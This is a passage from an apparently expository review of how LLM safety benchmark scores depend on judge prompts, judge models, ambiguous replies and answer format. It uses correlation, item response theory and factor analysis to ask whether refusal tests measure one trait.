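In the same paper, changing the judge reversed the order of two models. Under the rules, attacks succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Haiku looked safer. Under the language-model judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The test had only 50 requests, so the first gap could be chance, but the 40-point jump in Haiku's rate is too large to be chance. Without human labels, it is unclear which order was right.

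### Twelve ways to instruct one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Zhang sent each of the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench once to each of six models, at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every reply under 12 prompts.

The prompts varied in two ways. Half told the judge to break the reply into separate claims and call it harmful if any claim gave usable dangerous information, while the other half asked for one overall verdict. Separately, half described the judge as a safety expert, and the rest used neutral language. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts produced about 28,800 judgments, of which 4.6% were unusable because of formatting errors.

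| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The gap between the lowest and highest rates averaged 13.4 points, and most of it came from wording that was supposed to make no difference. Among three versions of the same kind of prompt, the largest gap averaged 10.8 points.

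The rankings were steadier than the scores. The mean Kendall correlation between the rankings from two prompts was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so two rankings differed on the order of less than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under all 12 prompts.

Most of the reversals were among models in the middle of the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 under one prompt (5.8% against 7.9%) and less safe under another (16.8% against 15.0%). When Zhang resampled the 400 behaviours 1,000 times, at least two prompts gave different orders for this pair in 83.6% of the samples. Zhang also describes the top rank for safety, held by MiniMax M2, as stable. That seems too strong, since the order of MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 differed between prompts in 51.5% of the samples.

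The prompts also affected the models differently. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim check raised the average harmful rate of five models but lowered MiniMax M2's from about 3% to under 0.5%. Applying the same correction to all six models could not remove this effect.

Copyright requests caused much of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, perhaps because it is hard to say whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so this variation could move the overall score by about 10 points. The range was only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment, where the judge found no harmful replies. The main results therefore probably overstate how much the choice of prompt affects scores for biological or cyber misuse.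 However, 4.3 points is still large compared with the average harmful rate of 5.5% for chemical and biological requests.

When Zhang divided the same 12 prompts among three judge models in a second experiment, the mean Kendall correlation fell to 0.74. GLM-5 received all the prompts that had produced high rates in the first experiment, and its average harmful rate was 14.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 17% on those same prompts, so GLM-5 was, if anything, more lenient, although Zhang reports that it was harsher than the other two judges. Neither experiment included human labels, so neither can show which judge or prompt was most accurate.

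### Replies that are neither harmful nor safe

Small models often produce text that neither refuses nor helps, and such replies don't fit a choice between harmful and safe. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) studied this problem in 26 open models with at most 4 billion parameters. It collected 715,312 replies from four safety benchmarks, judged on a scale where 0 is harmful, 0.5 is ambiguous and 1 is safe.

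Averaging these scores can hide how much a ranking depends on the treatment of ambiguous replies. Suppose that 40% of model C's replies are safe, 50% are ambiguous and 10% are harmful, while 60% of model D's are safe and 40% are harmful. C scores 0.65 and D scores 0.60, so C appears slightly safer. C's score drops to 0.40, well below D's, if ambiguous replies count as harmful, and rises to 0.90 if they count as safe.

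Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings with ambiguous replies counted as harmful, counted as safe, scored in between, or left out. They also had verdicts from two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for 16 of the models on HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts.

| | HarmBench | Simple Safety Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous verdicts, GPT-4o | 55% | 6% |
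| Ambiguous verdicts, Llama | 47% | 3% |
| Exact agreement between the judges | 75% | 81% |
| Average range of a model's rank, GPT-4o | 7.4 places | 0.8 places |
| Average range of a model's rank, Llama | 4.5 places | 1.2 places |

On HarmBench, a typical model's rank could shift by about seven places out of 16 even if every reply and verdict stayed the same. The judges also differed in a consistent direction, which the 75% agreement figure does not show. GPT-4o labeled about 7% of the replies harmful, and Llama labeled about 16%. In 261 cases, Llama's verdict was harmful and GPT-4o's was safe, while the reverse happened only twice.

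These results are a good reason to report ambiguous replies separately. They are less relevant to leading models, because models with at least 7 billion parameters had a much lower rate of ambiguous verdicts on one of the benchmarks. Shaik and colleagues also had no human labels, and "ambiguous" may often be the right verdict on gibberish.

### Shared judges and agreement between benchmarks

The trait-and-method formula also applies to judges, because benchmarks that use the same judge share a method. Suppose that half of the variance in each of two benchmarks' scores comes from the models' true success rates, which correlate at 0.5 across the benchmarks, and the other half comes from judge errors unrelated to true safety. If both benchmarks use the same judge, and it makes the same errors on both sets of replies, the scores correlate at 0.75. If they use different judges with unrelated errors,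 the correlation falls to 0.25.

As with test recognition, a judge's errors change the correlation only if they differ between the tested models. Different judges may share errors, for example if they have the same base model or were trained on each other's verdicts, so using two judges doesn't guarantee two independent methods.

In Zhang's second experiment, rankings agreed less when the prompts were divided among three judge models, which is consistent with this account. But those judges all scored the same replies to one benchmark, and a direct test would need replies to two benchmarks.

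### Correcting the errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for expected ASR can be turned around:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends applying it to language-model judges, estimating the error rates from a sample of human-labelled replies, and reporting a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example of the two equally unsafe systems, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for B.

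This correction works only if the judge's error rates were measured on the model being scored. If testers applied the average rates for A and B (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) to both, the corrected scores would be 0.38 and 0.62, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes that the judge makes the same errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and, where relevant, each attack.

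A judge's error rates also depend on the data. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 82% of the replies in one dataset and 90% in another. Testers who correct their scores with an error rate from an earlier paper could easily make them less accurate.

A weak judge also magnifies errors in the measured ASR. If the TPR is 0.6 and the FPR is 0.4, the formula divides by their difference, 0.2, so an error of 2 points in the ASR becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

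Scores for very safe models are the hardest to correct, because estimating the judge's true positive rate (TPR) requires people to find truly harmful replies, which these models rarely give. If only 2% of a model's replies are harmful, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen replies to find 100 harmful ones. Reading more of the suspicious replies would save time, but it makes the estimate harder to get right.

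*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, argues that even a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked the judge independently. If the judge's TPR is known, some limit can be calculated. For example, if a judge finds no successes in 400 replies, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the reported ASR is about 0.75%. If the judge catches only a fifth of harmful replies, the true rate could still be almost 4%.

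### Panels, and whether large differences survive

Panels need fewer human labels, but they can reduce errors only if their members make different mistakes. Three independent judges, each with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, would have a TPR of 0.97 and an FPR of 0.03 under majority vote. If a positive verdict had to be unanimous, the FPR would be only 0.001, but the TPR would fall to 0.73.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two language-model judges and a refusal-phrase rule to choose the prompts for a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. This reduces dependence on any one judge, but it could favour prompts whose replies both language models misjudge, so a separate human check would still be useful.

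In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues compared each attack's success rate under its own judge with its rate under a panel of three judges that had to agree. On GPT-4o, one attack fell from 87% to 18%, while another fell only from 74% to 65%. The attack with the highest original rate, 92%, dropped to third place. Against that attack, GPT-4o looked safer than Llama 3 70B according to the attack's own judge (92% against 97%) but less safe according to the panel (49% against 44%).

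The panel could only lower the scores, because each attack's own judge was one of the three. It may also underrate attacks that stop as soon as a lenient judge marks a response as a success, since they might have continued and succeeded under a stricter judge.

Large safety differences may still survive a change of judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored 79 models with both a refusal-phrase search and a GPT-4o mini judge. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87, which is strong agreement for two such different judges, especially as GPT-4o mini scored only 493 of the 2,622 prompts.

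But those models ranged from very small open ones to leading commercial ones of early 2025, and a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. Both judges also treated blocked and empty replies as refusals, which would make them agree more. The result supports using either judge to separate very weak models from strong ones, but it is much weaker evidence about models a few points apart, as GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 were in Zhang's test of the 12 prompts.

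A lenient judge may hide even a large difference between models. GPT-5 stayed first in MT-JailBench when the judge changed, as it had when the budget changed, but the size of its lead again varied. Under one attack, the attack success rates were 81% for GPT-5 and 84% for Llama 3 8B with the original judge, but 21% and 42% when all three judges had to agree.

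## What studies across many benchmarks find

Prompts, attempts and judges can all change a score, but measuring how much real benchmarks agree requires results from many models. Most of the evidence comes from two studies from September 2026. Desai and colleagues compared 56 existing benchmarks with each other, and *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared existing safety tests with newly generated prompts.

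### How the benchmarks got their labels

Desai and colleagues took their benchmarks mainly from HELM and the SafetyPrompts review. They left out any that needed human grading or a multi-turn conversation, so their results apply only to single messages. Of the 56 benchmarks, 17 test capabilities such as reasoning and 39 test safety.

The researchers first had to decide which benchmarks measured the same thing before they could check whether those benchmarks agreed. They copied the phrases that each benchmark's makers had used to describe its purpose, and gave benchmarks with similar purposes the same label, called an "assigned concept". For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety" dataset as "safety detection". They used seven labels for the safety benchmarks: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe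 behaviour.

The ten scores with the refusal label come from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, WildGuardTest, two language versions of XSafety, two tasks from SG-Bench, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest, OR-Bench and SGXSTest (a version of XSTest for Singapore). One of the SG-Bench tasks uses jailbreak prompts and the other multiple-choice questions.

These labels are broad, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, and each score combines all the harms in its benchmark. The study can therefore show whether general tests of refusal agree, but not whether two cybercrime tests agree more with each other than with a harassment test.

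All 53 models answered at a temperature of 1, and their replies to refusal tests were cut off after 200 tokens. This limit may have hidden some harmful answers, since a model can begin with a long disclaimer and give the dangerous details later.

Besides the four saturated benchmarks, the study dropped four whose scores depended too much on the form of the answer. One was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. The instructions require a one-word answer, but for 52 of the 1,000 items the correct answer is a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong. Desai and colleagues found such problems by comparing their rankings with HELM's, but the two datasets had only three models in common. None of the 14 benchmarks they compared tests refusal, so the refusal scores had no outside check of this kind.

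### Uneven agreement among refusal tests

The remaining 48 benchmarks form 1,128 pairs. Desai and colleagues calculated each pair's rank correlation across the models, then averaged the correlations separately for same-label and different-label pairs.

Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed better than safety benchmarks with the same label, with a mean correlation 0.29 higher. Correlations among tests of refusal, safety detection and bias varied widely and were often close to zero or negative, so two published "refusal" scores can be almost unrelated. The gap in mean correlation between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models do not explain the weak agreement.

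The multiple-choice task from SG-Bench probably explains some of the low correlations. It asks the model to pick one of two options instead of responding to a harmful request, and scores on the task correlate at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests. But the task can hardly explain all the variation, because it appears in nine of the 45 pairs of refusal scores, and even the middle half of the correlations between refusal scores covers a wide range.

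Noise may be another cause. The study treated a benchmark as saturated only if the gap between the best and median scores was less than 5% of the scale. If the best model refuses every harmful request and the median model refuses 94%, the benchmark would not count as saturated, even though half of the models are within 6 points of each other. With 200 unsafe prompts, as in XSTest, the standard error of a 94% refusal rate is about 1.7 points, so chance would decide the order of many of these models and weaken the correlations with other benchmarks.

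Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like refusal may have several parts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found some evidence for this within a single benchmark. One underlying factor was not enough to explain the HarmBench results of the models on the HELM Safety leaderboard.

### One shared trait or two

Rankings use only total scores. Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks item by item, using a simple form of item response theory (IRT), which explains each pass or fail by a hidden trait of the model and the difficulty of the item:

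$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's trait and b is the item's difficulty. When θ equals b, the model has a 50% chance of passing the item.

They fitted this formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single trait value θ for each model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. Suppose a model's θ is 2 on one benchmark and -1 on the other. On items with a difficulty of 0, its chances of passing are 88% and 27%, but a shared θ of 0.5 would predict 62% on both. If the model's two θ values were nearly equal, a single value would predict its results about as well as two.

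To compare the two versions fairly, they cut the larger benchmark down to the size of the smaller one, hid a fifth of the results, fitted both versions to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the average rise in AUC when each benchmark had its own trait.

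| Benchmarks in the pair | Gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gain for two refusal tests is closer to the gain for capability tests than to the average for safety tests. By this measure, refusal is one of the more coherent safety concepts, even though its rankings vary a lot. The confidence intervals around these averages are narrow (0.021 to 0.022 for refusal), but they come from resampling items and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models.

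The largest gain in the table is for pairs that combine refusal with over-refusal. Models that rank higher on one tend to rank lower on the other, with a mean correlation of -0.42 when both scores count desirable behaviour (a high over-refusal score means answering harmless requests). Desai and colleagues call this a strong inverse relation, although a model's rank on one is far from determining its rank on the other. The correlation was weaker among the newer models (-0.30) than among the older ones (-0.51).

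The study interprets the gain of 0.062 as evidence that refusal and over-refusal need separate traits. But the shared-trait formula assumes that a higher θ raises the chance of passing on both benchmarks. If models differed only in how readily they refuse any request, that one trait would raise refusal scores and lower over-refusal scores. The shared formula would then fit badly and separate traits would fit well, even though a single trait explained everything. For this reason, the study reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks before comparing them with capability tests, but it doesn't mention reversing over-refusal scores. The gain is therefore good evidence that the two scores are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that two distinct traits produce them.

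### Benchmarks that fit another label better

If a benchmark agrees poorly with others of its label, it may be measuring something else. Desai and colleagues test this with a relabelling statistic:

$$\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{proposed label}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{current label}}$$

Each term is the benchmark's average absolute correlation with the tests under one label. The correlations are absolute because a benchmark that ranks models in exactly the reverse order of a reasoning test is still closely related to reasoning. A positive result favours the proposed label.

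For BBQ accuracy, the statistic was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This may be because a model can get a BBQ question wrong by misreading the text as well as by relying on a stereotype. In one item, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

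A second fairness test fitted knowledge better than bias, by 0.14. This result deserves less weight than the one for BBQ, because the researchers chose the test after noticing its high correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the same data, whereas the idea about BBQ came from an earlier study. OR-Bench, which they included for contrast, fitted over-refusal much better than any of three capability labels, by 0.52 to 0.62.

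They did not report this test for WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP shares the label "unsafe behaviour" with tests of flattery and of risky goals in advanced AI, so readers can infer little about misuse from the label. Benchmarks in this group correlate strongly and negatively with capability tests when a model's ignorance is scored as safe.

WMDP also counts refusals as wrong answers, so a knowledgeable model that refuses many questions can score about the same as one that knows almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. If it had answered 80% of the other 334 correctly, its accuracy would have been 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

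*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit AI research institute Ai2, supports these results with a different method. It analyzed the results of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks, without any information about what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The sign of the safety dimension is arbitrary, so the table reverses it to give refusal tests positive values.

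| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| StrongREJECT | -0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | -0.89 | -0.21 |

Scores on HarmBench, WildGuardTest and StrongREJECT are correlated, while BBQ and WMDP mostly reflect reasoning. XSTest reflects both safety and reasoning, probably because it combines safe and unsafe prompts. HarmBench's copyright requests were much less related to safety than its other requests. Verdicts on them also varied the most when the judge's instructions changed, which is another reason to report them separately. All of the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different selection of benchmarks might produce other dimensions.

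### Answer format as a method effect

The SG-Bench multiple-choice task ranks models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. Desai and colleagues therefore investigated whether a shared answer format predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept does. They sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a correct answer, and free answers that a language model judges.

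For every pair of benchmarks, they recorded the correlation between the two rankings, whether the concepts matched, and whether the formats matched. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of match adds to the correlation when the other stays the same. Pairs that share a benchmark are not independent, so they used a partial Mantel test, which repeatedly shuffles the benchmarks to see how large the coefficients get by chance.

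| How the study coded format | Coefficient for shared format | Coefficient for shared concept |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Model-judged or not | 0.526 | -0.058 |

With three format categories, a shared concept and a shared format both predict higher agreement between benchmarks, and format is about twice as strong a predictor. When format records only whether a language model judges the answers, the effect of concept disappears. These results could mean that benchmarks agree because of how they collect and judge answers, regardless of what they set out to measure, but they don't establish it.

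That conclusion is too strong, because the study could not vary concept and format independently. Screening left eight reasoning tests, two comprehension tests and ten refusal tests. A language model judges nine of the refusal tests and none of the other eleven tests. With format coded as model-judged or not, the 190 pairs of tests divide as follows.

| | Same concept | Different concept |
|---|---|---|
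| Same format | 65 pairs | 26 pairs |
| Different format | 9 pairs | 90 pairs |

In 155 of the pairs, concept and format either both match or both differ, so they can't separate the two explanations. The result depends on the other 35. Sixteen of those combine a reasoning test with a comprehension test, and the two tests could agree just because both depend on general ability, which Desai and colleagues did not remove from the scores. The other 19 all involve the SG-Bench multiple-choice task, so for refusal, the evidence that format matters more than concept comes from one benchmark.

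That benchmark may also measure something different from the others. Choosing the better of two options requires a model to recognise which one is safe, whereas a free answer shows what the model does when someone asks for help. A model could recognise the safe option and still respond badly to a harmful request. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to present the same harmful requests in both formats.

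"Format" also covers several differences at once. The tests scored by a judge model have longer answers and no system prompt, while most of the others instruct the model to reply with a letter or a few words. Sharing a judge is unlikely to explain all of the agreement among refusal tests, because HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, WildGuardTest and SG-Bench each use their own judge model.

XSTest, SGXSTest, OR-Bench and XSafety shared a judge, a Qwen model. When Desai and colleagues replaced it with a Llama model, their main results barely changed, and the difference between the format and concept coefficients stayed at 0.58, so the results don't depend on Qwen in particular. But all four benchmarks still shared a judge after the change, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharing a judge raises the correlations. Giving each benchmark a different judge would be a better test of that.

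Judges can disagree more about harmful compliance than about over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that verdicts from a Llama judge and a Qwen judge correlated at 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on harmful compliance in borderline replies. Changing the judge could therefore affect results more on a benchmark with many such replies.

The clearest method effect in the study is among tests of bias, where the design is closer to a full multitrait-multimethod matrix because several benchmarks measure both gender bias and racial bias. Scores for different kinds of bias from the same benchmark correlated, on average, 0.72 higher than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. This pattern badly fails Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. Method effects in AI benchmarks can therefore be large, but their size for refusal tests could be quite different.

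### Old and new prompts for the same trait

Deniz and colleagues came closer to changing one part of the method at a time. They began with aiXamine, a safety leaderboard they had helped build. Its safety score is the average of nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Perspective API to measure whether the model's output contains harmful language.

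They then used a language model to write new harmful prompts from reports of real AI incidents and older collections of harmful requests, and a program to produce reworded versions. From 4,656 candidates, they selected 1,768, mainly for how well the prompts separated a panel of models. As a check, two people labelled 200 of the prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5%. The table shows how rankings on the existing tests correlated with rankings on the new prompts.

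| Existing tests | Rank correlation with new prompts |
|---|---|
| All nine, averaged | -0.044 |
| Seven refusal tests, averaged | 0.851 |
| Refusal tests, one at a time | 0.26 to 0.83 |
| OpenAI moderation | -0.23 |
| Perspective API | -0.32 |

The average of all nine tests had almost no relation to the new results, while the refusal tests alone agreed with them closely. Deniz and colleagues call this problem "construct mixing".

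Two tests could cancel out seven because differences in the average come mostly from the tests where models differ most, and the refusal tests were nearly saturated. Suppose a model scores 98% on eight of the tests and 42% on the ninth, where 42% is roughly what the Qwen 3.5 models scored on OpenAI moderation. Its average is about 92%, which would put it near 18th place out of 24. The paper's explanation for these low moderation scores is that models that refuse produce little text for the moderation tools to assess. This is incomplete, since a short refusal should normally count as clean.

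The correlation also depends heavily on which models are included. Five versions of Qwen 3.5 have the five lowest scores on the nine-test average but are among the top seven on the new prompts. Across all 24 models in the paper's main results, the correlation between the nine-test average and the new prompts works out at about -0.14. Without the Qwen 3.5 models, it rises to about 0.36. Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 among ten models that HELM Safety also covers, none of them from Qwen. Mixing different constructs can clearly damage a ranking, but the Qwen 3.5 models account for much of the near-zero correlation.

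The figure of 0.851 is evidence of convergence across one change of method, the use of new prompts. Both sets of tests measure the same trait, refusal of harmful requests, and much of the method is also the same. In both, a model writes a free answer to a request, and an automated judge decides whether the answer is safe. Because the two sets of tests are fairly similar, the figure is closer to reliability, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, than a comparison with multiple-choice tests, long conversations or agents would be. The new prompts are also not completely independent of the old ones, since some of their source material came from existing collections.

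Even so, the result addresses a serious worry about public benchmarks. If some models had memorised the old prompts, their refusal rates should have dropped more than those of other models when the prompts changed, and the ranking should have changed substantially. The high correlation suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. However, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 94% on the nine old tests and behaved safely on only 52% of the new prompts. The researchers had selected those prompts partly for difficulty, so the drop can't show how much the old tests overstated the model's safety.

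The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. Gemma 3 27B is safe on 85.5% of the new prompts in the main results but on 13.5% in a comparison of judges, apparently under the same main judge. The nine-test average is nearly uncorrelated with either set of scores. The 0.851 figure is harder to check because the paper doesn't print each model's average on the seven refusal tests.

The old and new refusal tests correlate at 0.851, but they may agree about which models refuse a lot in general rather than which ones recognise harm. On newly generated prompts, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. The 0.851 is barely higher, so it only just meets Campbell and Fiske's third criterion. With about 20 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.94.

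## Whether one trait lies behind the scores

Two refusal tests can rank models alike because one trait drives both, because two related traits do, or because the tests share a method. Total scores don't separate these explanations very well. Results on individual prompts are more informative, because if a single tendency to refuse harmful requests lay behind a benchmark, it would predict which prompts a model refuses as well as how many. Several studies from 2026 examine safety benchmarks this way using item response theory (IRT), which Desai and colleagues used in its simplest form.

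### Difficulty and discrimination

In the simplest form, items differ only in difficulty. The more common two-parameter form also gives each item a discrimination, a:

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

As before, θ is the model's trait and b is the item's difficulty. An item's discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ moves past b. Suppose two harmful prompts both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 0.5 and the second has a discrimination of 3. A model with θ = 1 refuses the first prompt 62% of the time, and a model with θ = -1 refuses it 38% of the time. For the second prompt, the figures are 95% and 5%, so a single reply to it is much better evidence of which model wrote it. Estimates of θ therefore give more weight to discriminating items, while an attack success rate counts every item equally.

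*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to eight safety benchmarks. Item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so treating all items as equally informative is a poor approximation.

These estimates can be unstable. Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers, but an AI benchmark may have a thousand items and fewer than 200 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI data often differ from the human data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and picked the 25 HarmBench items that looked most discriminating in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards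 typical values raised this to 76%.

IRT can also make models look far apart on a saturated benchmark, but differences near the ceiling depend on very few replies. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted one trait to each of six benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe replies to more than 95% of the prompts, yet their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. On a hypothetical test with 1,000 equally difficult items, each with a discrimination of 1, going from two unsafe replies to one would raise θ by about 0.7, while going from 500 to 499 would raise it by 0.004. θ also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks.

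### How to count the traits

Factor analysis, which psychologists apply to the multitrait-multimethod matrix, can also help to show how many hidden factors a set of scores needs. Suppose one factor drives the scores on several benchmarks, and nothing else connects them. If λ is each benchmark's correlation with the factor, known as its loading, then

$$\text{corr}(X_i, X_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

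A single factor can explain a strong negative correlation as easily as a positive one. For example, if three scores have loadings of 0.95, 0.94 and -0.75 on one factor, the first two correlate at 0.89 and each correlates with the third at -0.71.

A single factor fitted to three benchmarks can easily match their three correlations with its three loadings, so a good fit is weak evidence that one trait lies behind the scores. With eight benchmarks, the factor has only eight loadings to match 28 correlations. If large errors remain, the researcher adds a second factor, then a third, until another factor would reduce the errors little.

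Multidimensional IRT does something similar with individual items:

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + \dots + d)}}$$

Each θ is one of the model's traits, each a is how strongly the item depends on that trait, and d is how easy the item is overall. Researchers can estimate every a freely or decide beforehand which items depend on which traits. Adding traits should never worsen the fit to the data used for fitting, so a fair comparison uses results held out from fitting or a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

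Neither method shows what a factor represents. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), things other than the intended ability, such as formatting artefacts and contamination, can affect results across many items. A factor may therefore reflect a trait or a method effect, and its name is the researcher's interpretation.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

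Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from 192 models, from small open ones to commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. For the 134 models with a valid verdict on every item, they estimated a separate θ on each of the eight benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the estimates.

One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The paper names the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". The table lists the benchmarks behind each factor, with the paper's description of what they test.

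| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
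| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate very strongly (0.89) for benchmarks from different teams. Both have strong negative correlations (-0.67 to -0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, where a high score means the model answers harmless requests that look harmful.

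A single trait of strictness explains the scores on these three benchmarks quite well, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end from the other two. Even when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted only one trait to all the items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench loaded on it at about 0.9 and OR-Bench-Hard at -0.64. This strengthens the suspicion that the shared-trait formula of Desai and colleagues made refusal and over-refusal look more separate than they are.

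The trade-off doesn't appear in every test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared how often 72 models carried out harmful instructions with how often they refused harmless ones. If strictness drove both rates, they should have a strong negative correlation, but the rank correlation was only -0.099. Most of the models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which left little over-refusal to explain. The trade-off may depend on harmless requests that look dangerous, as those in OR-Bench-Hard do.

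The number of factors is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. Two common criteria favour three factors, but a variant of one of them favours two. A direct analysis of 5,055 items also favours two under a criterion that heavily penalises extra parameters. However, predictions for models left out of the fitting improved with a third factor and, slightly, with a fourth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" reliable and describe their factor names as summaries rather than validated constructs.

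### A factor for each kind of judge

The factor names fit some of the benchmarks badly. AdvBench consists of short, openly harmful requests with hardly any context, yet it helps define the "contextual harm" factor. Do-Not-Answer tests refusal but is grouped under "truthfulness". The five benchmarks the paper labels tests of harm refusal are spread over all three factors.

The type of judge matches the factors much better. All four benchmarks with a language-model judge belong to refusal strictness, and the two with phrase matching make up contextual harm. The remaining two use a classifier and a trained similarity measure. A random group of four out of the eight benchmarks would match refusal strictness exactly only one time in 70, but the groups aren't random, because benchmarks with similar judges may also have similar content.

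So the factors may partly be method effects. This is an inference from the paper's list of judges, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss it. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, tests of one trait have split across factors by method, and AdvBench shares a factor with a test of a different trait that uses the same method.

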